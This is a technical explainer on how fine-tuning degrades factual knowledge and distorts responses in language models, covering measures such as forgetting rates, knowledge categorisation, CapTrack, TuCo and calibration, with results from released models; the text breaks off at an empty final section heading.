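# How fine-tuning degrades knowledge and distorts responses in foundation models

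## What is fine-tuning, and what can it damage?

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually a foundation model. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data so that they can serve many uses. The most familiar are the language models behind chat assistants. A hospital might fine-tune one on discharge letters, or a software company on its own code. By then the model's developer has already fine-tuned it several times to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

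Fine-tuning often does what its designers want, but it also changes the model in ways they didn't intend. A model fine-tuned on tax law may get a geography question wrong that it used to answer correctly, or may give the right answer with more confidence than the evidence allows. Most controlled experiments on this damage use open models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial systems.

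### From weights to words

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The calculation runs through billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and ends in one score for each token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose only two words could follow "The capital of Australia is": Canberra, with a score of 2.2, and Sydney, with a score of 0. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and $e^0$ is 1, Canberra gets a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

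The program produces "Canberra" only as long as its weights give that word the higher score; it doesn't look the answer up in a table of facts. Some parts of the network seem to matter more for facts than others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on questions whose answers it lacked. The model learned 94% of the new facts when they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, but about 1% when they updated only the attention layers, which carry information between positions.

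Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights on an enormous collection of text, making the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar, facts, writing styles and some skill at reasoning, along with any prejudices in the texts, including historical bias. It does not learn a habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

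Later training can change more than manners of this kind. If it couldn't, it would be hard to see how it could harm knowledge. *LIMA* proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use. Lambert rejects this as a general account, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise scores across a whole range of reasoning tests. Developers have also put a growing share of their computing into the later stages since DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for its pre-training.

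### Why training on one example changes other answers

A training step starts from an error. The algorithm computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. Because the same weights produce every answer, a step that improves one answer also changes others, and it matters which ones change and by how much.

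Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks that side effect into three factors. After one step on a training example $x_u$ with label $y_u$, the change in the log-probabilities for some other example $x_o$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

The factor $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction for the training example and that example's target. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, a training text that ends in "Canberra" produces a gap of only 0.1, while one that ends in "Sydney" produces a gap nine times as large, in the opposite direction. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two examples are to the network, based on how much changes to the same weights would affect both. $\mathcal{A}$ rescales the result according to the current prediction for $x_o$. The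 formula is a first-order approximation, good for single steps at a small learning rate.

Ren illustrates it with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for that image, as it should. It also raises the probability of "4" when the network receives a 9, because the two shapes resemble each other, while the prediction for a 0 hardly moves. (Ren used a large learning rate to make the effect visible.)

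Fine-tuning works because of this spillover. A few thousand polite, well-organised answers can improve the answers to millions of questions outside the training set, because the change carries over to similar inputs. But it also carries over to inputs where it is incorrect. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) applied the same analysis to language models and offered an explanation, which they call hypothetical, for an error in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B.

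### The main kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions paired with good responses. Without it, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals.

Preference training uses judgements that one answer is better than another. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training adjusts the language model towards answers the second model scores highly. RL with a checkable reward replaces the judgements with a test. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, an answer key or a test program marks the attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

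Continued pre-training keeps the next-token objective of pre-training but uses text from one domain, language or period, such as case law or last year's news. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Because it only determines which weights are trained, it can be used with any of these objectives. According to Lambert, the fine-tuning services that companies sell to developers generally combine a method like LoRA with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

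Developers run these stages one after another and call the sequence post-training. Tülu 3's post-training used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about ten thousand problems with checkable answers. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each round can erode what earlier rounds established. So by the time a customer first fine-tunes a model, it may already have lost some of what it had learned.

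### KL divergence

To discuss how far training has moved a model, researchers need a number for the difference between its outputs before and after. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The result is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Take the Australian example again, and suppose that fine-tuning has moved the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). With natural logarithms, the divergence of the old distribution from the new one is

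$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 \approx 0.23$$

With the two distributions swapped, it is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.243 + 0.555 \approx 0.31$$

The results differ because each calculation weights its terms by the probabilities of the first-named distribution. In the second calculation, that is the tuned model, and most of the total comes from Sydney, which now has four times its old probability. Lambert calls this direction the reverse KL. Developers most often add this direction to preference training as a penalty, because it heavily penalizes putting probability where the original model put little. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model came first.

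The figure also doesn't count wrong answers. In the example, Canberra remains the more probable word, so a test that checks only the top answer would show no change. But if the original probabilities had been 0.51 and 0.49, a shift to 0.49 and 0.51 would turn a right answer into a wrong one with a divergence of only about 0.0008.

### Catastrophic interference

The problem is older than language models. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that include a one. Once it had mastered them, they taught it the sums that include a two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. The network initially got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in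 both sets.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, also found that networks trained on items in sequence rapidly forgot the earlier ones. More training did not reliably make the networks better at distinguishing trained items from new ones, and sometimes made them worse.

People also forget, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, subjects who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) slowly forgot those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting in their network catastrophic interference. It occurred when the network learned the old material first and then the new, but not when it practised both together.

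French traces forgetting to the shared weights that make such networks useful. Because one set of weights stores everything, the network can generalise from what it has learned to new cases, but new learning can also overwrite old. The difficulty of staying open to new input without losing what is already stored is called the stability–plasticity trade-off. A lookup table is an extreme case, since a new entry never disturbs an old one but the table cannot generalise. Some early remedies made networks slightly more like lookup tables by letting fewer units respond to each input, so that stored patterns overlapped less. This reduced forgetting but also made the networks worse at handling new examples.

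Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported in 1993 that in domains with a lot of internal structure, a network first trained on a random sample of the material no longer suffered catastrophic interference from later learning. Language has such structure, and a foundation model has seen a far larger sample of it than anyone could have used in 1993, so it might be expected to resist this interference too. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters partly support this: fine-tuning on new facts made the models forget some old ones, but far from all of them. The trade-off between learning and retention remains, however, and Kaplan and colleagues restate it for facts. The more readily a model takes in new facts, the more it risks losing existing ones.

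### Three kinds of damage

Early researchers soon had to consider what "forgotten" means. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff tested whether a network still produced the old answer. Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg measured how long it took to relearn the old material, and often found that a network that seemed to have lost everything recovered it very quickly. Later work showed that networks did not always recover so easily. When a fine-tuned language model gives a wrong answer, it is similarly unclear whether the knowledge is gone, and three invented cases show what might have caused the error.

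Suppose a publisher fine-tunes a model on cookery books, and the model loses the fact that Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. It used to name him correctly. Now it names someone else however the question is put, fails to pick Utzon from a list, and needs as much training to relearn his name as it would to learn one absent from all its earlier training.

A bank fine-tunes a model to answer customers in a single short sentence. When asked which planet is the largest, the model now answers "Saturn". It still answers "Jupiter" if the question is in the format the original model normally received. The fact is still in the weights, but the model doesn't retrieve it when answering in the new way.

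Suppose a health website fine-tunes a model on brisk, confident replies. The original model's answers included a possible interaction between a herbal remedy and a medicine, with a caveat that the evidence was thin. The tuned model's answers still include the interaction but distort it by presenting it as settled.

The cookery and bank models both show knowledge degradation, meaning they have become less able to give correct answers that they could give before. A simple before-and-after test shows forgetting in both but does not distinguish the two problems, although the bank's may be much easier to fix. The health website's model shows response distortion, an unintended change in how a model answers, which a test that only checks for the right fact would not detect.

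### Two meanings of hallucination

Writers on fine-tuning often call the damage hallucination, a word they use in two senses. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false, whatever its cause. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses the word this way and treats poor fine-tuning as one of several causes, along with overfitting (memorising training examples instead of learning general patterns) and aspects of a model's design. In one of its examples, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on a small collection of legal texts sometimes produced non-existent legal sources.

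Kaplan and colleagues share a narrower definition of hallucination with several earlier studies: an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Every forgotten fact that leads to a wrong answer is therefore a hallucination by definition, not because of a finding about models. The definition also excludes much of what most people would call hallucination. If a model answered a question wrongly before fine-tuning and gives a more elaborate and confident wrong answer afterward, the new answer doesn't count. An invented court case counts only if the model could previously answer the question correctly.

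The narrow sense of hallucination is useful because it isolates what the model lost in fine-tuning, by comparing its answers with its own earlier ones. But when a study using this sense reports that fine-tuning increased hallucinations, it means that the model now gets wrong some questions it used to answer correctly. The result doesn't show that the model has become more inclined to make things up about subjects it never had right.

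## How is the damage measured?

The simplest check is to give a model the same test before and after fine-tuning and compare the scores. But the overall score can hide losses on some questions because gains on others offset them. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on science, common sense and arithmetic. After training, 3.56% of its answers had changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so its average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

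Averaging over several tests can also hide a large drop in one of them. When Cho and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to classify opinions in Chinese text, one learning rate lowered its mean accuracy on four unrelated tests by 3 points, but its accuracy on the worst-hit test fell by almost 20 points.

### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare the two sets of answers question by question. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable: remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Forgetting ($F$) is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it. Backward transfer ($BT$) is the share that went the other way:

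$$F = \frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}}}{N} \qquad BT = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{right}}}{N}$$

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) had already used the same fraction, under the name "negative flip rate", to measure errors that appear when a developer replaces one model with a newer one.

Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions with four options each. It answers 800 correctly before fine-tuning and 700 after. If 130 answers changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, $F$ is 13% and $BT$ is 3%. The two scores alone would show only the net drop of 10 percentage points.

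Some of the 130 may have been lucky guesses. A model that guesses can pick the right option once and a wrong one later without having forgotten anything. If two programs answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, comparing the second with the first would show 25% forgetting, because the first would be right on half the questions and the second would be wrong on half of those.

To correct for luck, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Every $k-1$ wrong guesses then imply one lucky guess. In the example, the 200 wrong answers before training imply about 67 lucky ones. Multiplying the share of lucky guesses by the error rate after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance, where $a$ stands for accuracy:

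$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}) = \frac{0.2}{3}\times 0.3 = 0.02$$

Subtracting this from the raw figure leaves 11% forgetting. The chance term for backward transfer works out to the same product, so $BT$ falls from 3% to 1%. (If a subtraction gives a negative number, Harmon and colleagues replace it with zero.)

The same reasoning limits how much a model can forget, since it can't forget what it never knew. The limit is $(k\,a_{\text{before}}-1)/(k-1)$, or about 73% in the example. It can be much lower than the test score, so a small loss on the test may only mean that the model knew little to begin with. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan et al., 2026) applies the formula to Janus-Pro-7B, a model that handles both text and images. The model answered about half the questions correctly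 on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, but by this estimate it knew only 32.3% of the answers.

Forgetting rates also depend on the denominator. Harmon and colleagues divide by all the questions, while Cho and colleagues divide by those the model originally answered correctly. The 130 lost answers are 13% of the 1,000 test questions but 16.25% of the 800 that the model originally answered correctly, so rates from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

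### How well the guessing correction holds up

The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Neither assumption is quite realistic. Models often favour an option because of its position or letter (option bias), and a model that had to guess on a question before training will probably have to guess again afterwards.

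In the worked example, if the model makes new guesses on the 67 questions it got right by luck, it should miss three-quarters of them, or about 50, but the formula allows for only 20. If it repeats its old guesses, it will miss none. The real contribution of chance could therefore be well above or below 2%.

An unchanged model can also give different answers to the same question, because the program usually picks each word partly at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise. It affects commercial systems too. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), all but one of the closed models changed their answers about as often when a question was repeated exactly as when its options were reordered.

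The correction misses most of this noise because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and takes the test twice with no training in between, it will appear to forget 16% of the test (0.8 × 0.2). The correction for a four-option test would remove only 1.3 points. Harmon and colleagues sampled their answers with some randomness, so their raw counts probably include some such flips. Running the original model twice would show how many.

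Comparing answers to the same questions is much better than comparing scores on different ones. It removes most of the random variation from the choice of questions, and according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, it can reveal differences several times smaller. But it can't show why an answer changed. Harmon and colleagues note that a model that loses an answer may still have the knowledge, even though their prompt no longer brings it out.

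### Finding out what the model knew

A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) therefore asked a model about each fact many times before fine-tuning it. They call this method SLiCK (sampling-based categorisation of knowledge).

They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" For each question they wrote ten prompts, each opening with four solved examples of the same type. With each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer, then 16 more answers with some randomness in the choice of words. That makes 170 answers per fact, and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. They sorted the facts into four categories:

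| Category | Most probable answers (10) | Randomly sampled answers (160) | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The categories help researchers interpret lost answers, since losing a HighlyKnown fact is much stronger evidence of damage than losing one the model gave once in 170 attempts. They also let researchers separate training examples that teach the model new facts from those that rehearse facts it has already learned, which is necessary when studying the effect of new facts.

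The labels predicted later behaviour well. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at the point of best performance, the models answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly and less than 2% of the Unknown ones. Using fewer than ten prompts made the Unknown label less reliable, as the tuned models then correctly answered more of the questions given that label.

Even so, "Unknown" may be too strong. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a model sometimes failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) ranked that answer above every wrong one. The procedure can also affect how facts near the boundaries are classified. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a similar scheme, warns that the number of samples and the amount of randomness can change a fact's category. *How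 Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) uses a coarser scheme of three categories, without WeaklyKnown.

The other problem is the amount of computation needed, which probes may reduce. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a probe that separates known from unknown facts before the model generates any text. Given one known and one unknown fact at random, the probe ranked them correctly about 95% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 89% for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. The test excluded facts that fall between known and unknown, which are the hardest to classify.

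### Beyond facts: CapTrack

A model can retain all its factual knowledge and still become worse to use. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) extends "forgetting" to any systematic change that harms what a model can do, how it behaves by default or how reliably it carries out instructions. Of the 13 earlier studies of forgetting it compares, nine tested factual knowledge, but half of the 14 abilities on its list appeared in none of them. For instance, no study checked whether a fine-tuned model still used software tools correctly, kept to an agreement made earlier in a conversation, cited the right source or gave answers of similar length.

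CapTrack puts these abilities into three groups and tests them with 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified:

| Group | What it covers | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, faithfulness to evidence, robustness | Reworded exam questions; arithmetic problems in ten languages |
| WILL: what it does by default | Willingness to answer, completeness, length, hedging, formatting | Harmful requests; everyday questions with no set format |
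| HOW: how reliably it carries out a task | Following instructions, output format, tool use, long conversations and documents, citations | Answers in a strict data format; follow-up requests that depend on earlier ones |

The modifications help separate skills that an ordinary test mixes together. To test formatting, for example, Thede and colleagues ask ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions but require the answer in a fixed, machine-readable structure. They score whether a program can read the answer separately from whether the answer is right.

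Fourteen of the 52 measures assess qualities that have no answer key, so another language model, GPT-4o-mini, acts as the judge. It makes narrow decisions, such as whether a passage supports a particular claim, and a fixed formula combines them into a score. Repeating the measurements with other judges changed the results by about 1.1 percentage points on average, far less than the differences between models and training methods.

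CapTrack reports each result as a percentage change from the original model's score. It counts a fall of less than 1% as none and one of more than 20% as catastrophic. This puts very different tests on one scale, but the same drop in points looks smaller for a model that started with a higher score. A fall from 80 to 76 points is a 5% loss, while a fall from 40 to 36 is a 10% loss. The scale also doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Shorter answers count as a decline in verbosity, though a law firm may have fine-tuned its model to give them.

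Keeping the groups apart prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following, but 16.4% lower on multilingual ones. However, Thede and colleagues compare average scores on each test, so lost and gained answers within a test can still cancel out. A thorough evaluation needs both their method, which shows which abilities have changed, and Harmon's, which shows how many answers were lost and gained behind each score.

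### Measuring fine-tuning's part in one response

All of these methods need a set of questions, but *TuCo* (Tuning Contribution; Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) estimates how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a single prompt. It uses the layered structure of language models. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and adds its output to that list. The final state determines the next word.

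At each layer, Nuti and colleagues feed the same hidden state to the fine-tuned layer and to the corresponding layer of the original model. The original layer's output is the pre-training component, $P_l$. The difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component, $T_l$. They add both to the hidden state, which reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, and go on to the next layer. After the last one, they sum each component over all the layers at the final position in the prompt and compare their sizes:

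$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\left\|\sum_l T_l\right\|}{\left\|\sum_l P_l\right\| + \left\|\sum_l T_l\right\|}$$

If the summed pre-training component has size 9 and the fine-tuning component has size 1, TuCo is 0.1. A value of 0 means the fine-tuning contributions are absent or cancel each other out.

Two experiments suggest that TuCo does measure fine-tuning's contribution. Fine-tuning mostly uses conversations, so it should contribute more to a chat than to ordinary web text. TuCo was higher for chats, and separated the two kinds of text well in eight of nine models. Nuti and colleagues also made the fine-tuning component larger or smaller while the models were running, and the models' answers changed accordingly. For example, enlarging it by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%.

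KL divergence is a simpler measure that compares the two models' final outputs, but it can miss changes along the way. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As the examples accumulated, the difference between the two models' final states initially shrank, while TuCo rose, showing that fine-tuning was contributing more inside the network.

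A high TuCo value may come from a useful correction or a harmful distortion, so TuCo doesn't measure damage by itself, and someone still has to judge the answer. It also doesn't fully separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pre-training. The original layers receive hidden states that fine-tuning has already altered in earlier layers, so some of its influence is counted in the pre-training component. The calculation requires the weights of both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models, which customers of closed commercial systems don't have. Nuti and colleagues tested open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

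### Confidence, variety and refusals

One measure of response distortion is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. Researchers can measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, from a percentage it outputs, or from how often it repeats the same answer when asked the question several times.

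The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 75% confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are correct. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so its calibration error is zero. After fine-tuning, the model gives the same 100 answers but is 90% confident in the first group. Its accuracy is still 69%, but its calibration error rises to 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

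A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. If a model that is right 69% of the time gave every answer a confidence of 69%, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell its good answers from its bad ones. Within a group of answers, overconfidence about medicine can also cancel underconfidence about geography. CapTrack measures hedging as the share of responses with a caveat or an expression of uncertainty. This is easier to collect, but it doesn't show whether the caveats appear where they are needed.

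Variety is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. A simple measure is the chance that two answers picked at random are different. If a model is asked ten times for the name of a new café and gives ten different names, the figure is 100%. If, after fine-tuning, it suggests "The Daily Grind" seven times and three other names once each, 24 of the 45 possible pairs differ, and the figure drops to 53%. Longer answers are rarely identical, so researchers have to compare their wording or meaning instead. The randomness setting must be the same before and after fine-tuning, since lowering it reduces variety without any training. A drop in variety is harmful for tasks with many good answers, such as naming a café, but usually an improvement for questions with one correct answer, such as the boiling point of water.

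A good model should point out when a question has no answer, as with "Who was king of France in 1990?" The refusal rate on unanswerable questions is the share of them on which the model does this. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so measuring refusals requires at least one other number, the refusal rate on questions that do have answers.

An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues shows why, although it used questions the model couldn't answer rather than questions without an answer. They replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the ordinary data answered every question and got 43% right. The first model was much more reliable when it answered, but it got only about 36% of the whole test right.

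It can also be hard to decide what counts as a good refusal. In one CapTrack test, Thede and colleagues cut off the end of long prompts, removing the question. They write that the model should recognise the gap and respond appropriately, but they score the share of prompts on which it attempts a response instead of refusing. An invented answer could therefore score as well as a request for the missing question, and a model that became more cautious could appear to have got worse.

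### Damage outside the tests

Even severe damage can leave a benchmark score almost unchanged. When Colasurdo and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B on Welsh text and then on anime images, its MMLU score fell only from 48.1% to 47.2%, but its perplexity on English Wikipedia articles rose from 13.7 to 230. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A value of 230 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 230 equally likely tokens. The MMLU test compared only the probabilities of fixed options, so the model never had to write a sentence.

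Adding a writing test would catch that failure, but others would always remain. Some behaviours appear only in one application, after a long conversation or in response to an unusual request. Large test suites also use samples to keep costs down, and samples can miss rare losses. Suppose a model knew a million facts before fine-tuning, and a random sample of 1,000 shows no forgetting. The model could still have forgotten up to about 0.3% of the million, or 3,000 facts, at the upper limit of 95% confidence.

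Testing a model on a random sample of questions can put an upper bound on how much it has forgotten, but only within the collection the questions came from. Nobody has a complete list of what a foundation model knows, so nobody can randomly sample all of its knowledge. A perfect score on questions from English-language encyclopedias puts no bound on how much the model has forgotten about Yoruba proverbs or the commands of a little-used programming library.

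## How much do fine-tuned models forget?

Most publicly released fine-tuned models have forgotten a modest share of what they could do before. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 of them with the models they were built from, and found that most had gone from right to wrong answers on between 5% and 13% of the test questions. One model had done so on almost none of the questions, and another on 29%. Earlier experiments found more forgetting, partly because of how researchers trained the models and partly because those models had so little knowledge to begin with.

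### The early alarm

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several open models on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, holding empathetic dialogues, writing questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. At each stage they used only that task's data. By the end, the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had dropped from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, from 59.2% to 49.2% on reasoning tests, and from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension.

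MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 25.6% is about what guessing would produce. Harmon's correction for guessing implies that BLOOMZ could answer about 11% of the questions without guessing before training and less than 1% after. It lost nearly all of the little knowledge the test could detect.

Luo and colleagues also concluded that broad instruction tuning protects a model against later forgetting, but only one of their two pairs of models supports this. LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU, while Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B after training on 52,000 general instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. But BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM did in knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

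Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, looked for a formula. The experiments used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B Chat, either on instructions or on news articles more recent than the model. The measure of forgetting was how badly the tuned model predicted the original model's own choice of next word in Wikipedia text. It rose with the number of trained weights and the number of training steps, but a straight line captured most of the pattern:

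$$L_f \approx a - b\,L_{ft}$$

Here $L_f$ is the forgetting, $L_{ft}$ is the model's remaining error on the new data, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The line accounted for about 95% of the variation with the instruction data and 97% with the news data. On this evidence, stopping early or training fewer weights reduces forgetting only to the extent that the model also learns less.

The measure counts every difference from the original model, including improvements. It also picks up changes that a test score doesn't show. After training on 6,400 instruction examples, the model's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model chose a different answer from the original on almost a third of the questions.

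Similar losses occur outside language models. *Fine-Tuning Can Cripple Your Foundation Model* (Mukhoti et al., 2024) found that after fine-tuning on one task, models trained to match images with text became worse at recognising concepts that weren't part of it.

### What released models lost

Harmon and colleagues tested models that people actually use. They used 12 public benchmarks covering close to 100 subject areas, and each model reasoned in writing before it chose an option. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of all the questions in a category after the correction for guessing.

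| Training | Model | Forgotten, all categories | Gained, all categories | Forgotten, "culture" | Forgotten, "knowledge" | Gained, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Continued pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
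| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning, from a pre-trained model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 11.7 | 35.0 |
| Reasoning, from a pre-trained model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 22.5 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 14.7 |
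| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 10.4 |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 33.8 | 6.9 |

Models often gained more correct answers than they lost during instruction tuning and reasoning training. R1 Distill Llama 8B lost correct answers on 3.3% of the mathematics questions and gained them on 35.0%. In logic, it lost 4.8% and gained 28.9%. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better use of knowledge the model already had. A model that has only been pre-trained often needs a carefully written prompt to produce an answer it has already learned, and later training removes that need.

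The losses were highest in two categories, culture and knowledge, but neither category tests its subject broadly. "Culture" consists of two short tests, one on sports and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" combines two sections of MMLU with a reading-comprehension test and an object-counting test. Losses were much smaller in academic subjects. Llama 3.1 Instruct forgot roughly a quarter of the culture questions, but only 7.6% of those on the liberal arts (such as history, law and philosophy) and 5.9% of those on science and technology. The high losses in culture and knowledge are therefore not good evidence that instruction tuning removes knowledge of the world in general.

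The heaviest losses followed large amounts of narrow training. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge, by the guessing estimate. It lost 17.1% of the mathematics questions even though it had been trained on mathematics, which may mean that it became worse at this kind of test rather than at mathematics. Harmon and colleagues found failures of that sort when they read individual answers from other models. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the instructions asked for a letter, so the scoring software could miss a correct answer.

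INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, is at the other extreme. It lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its reinforcement learning left it largely unchanged. If so, these figures suggest that roughly one or two in a hundred of a strong model's answers flip by chance. Weaker models' answers probably flip more often, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 6.7% that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost in instruction tuning.

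### Chat models retrained for law and medicine

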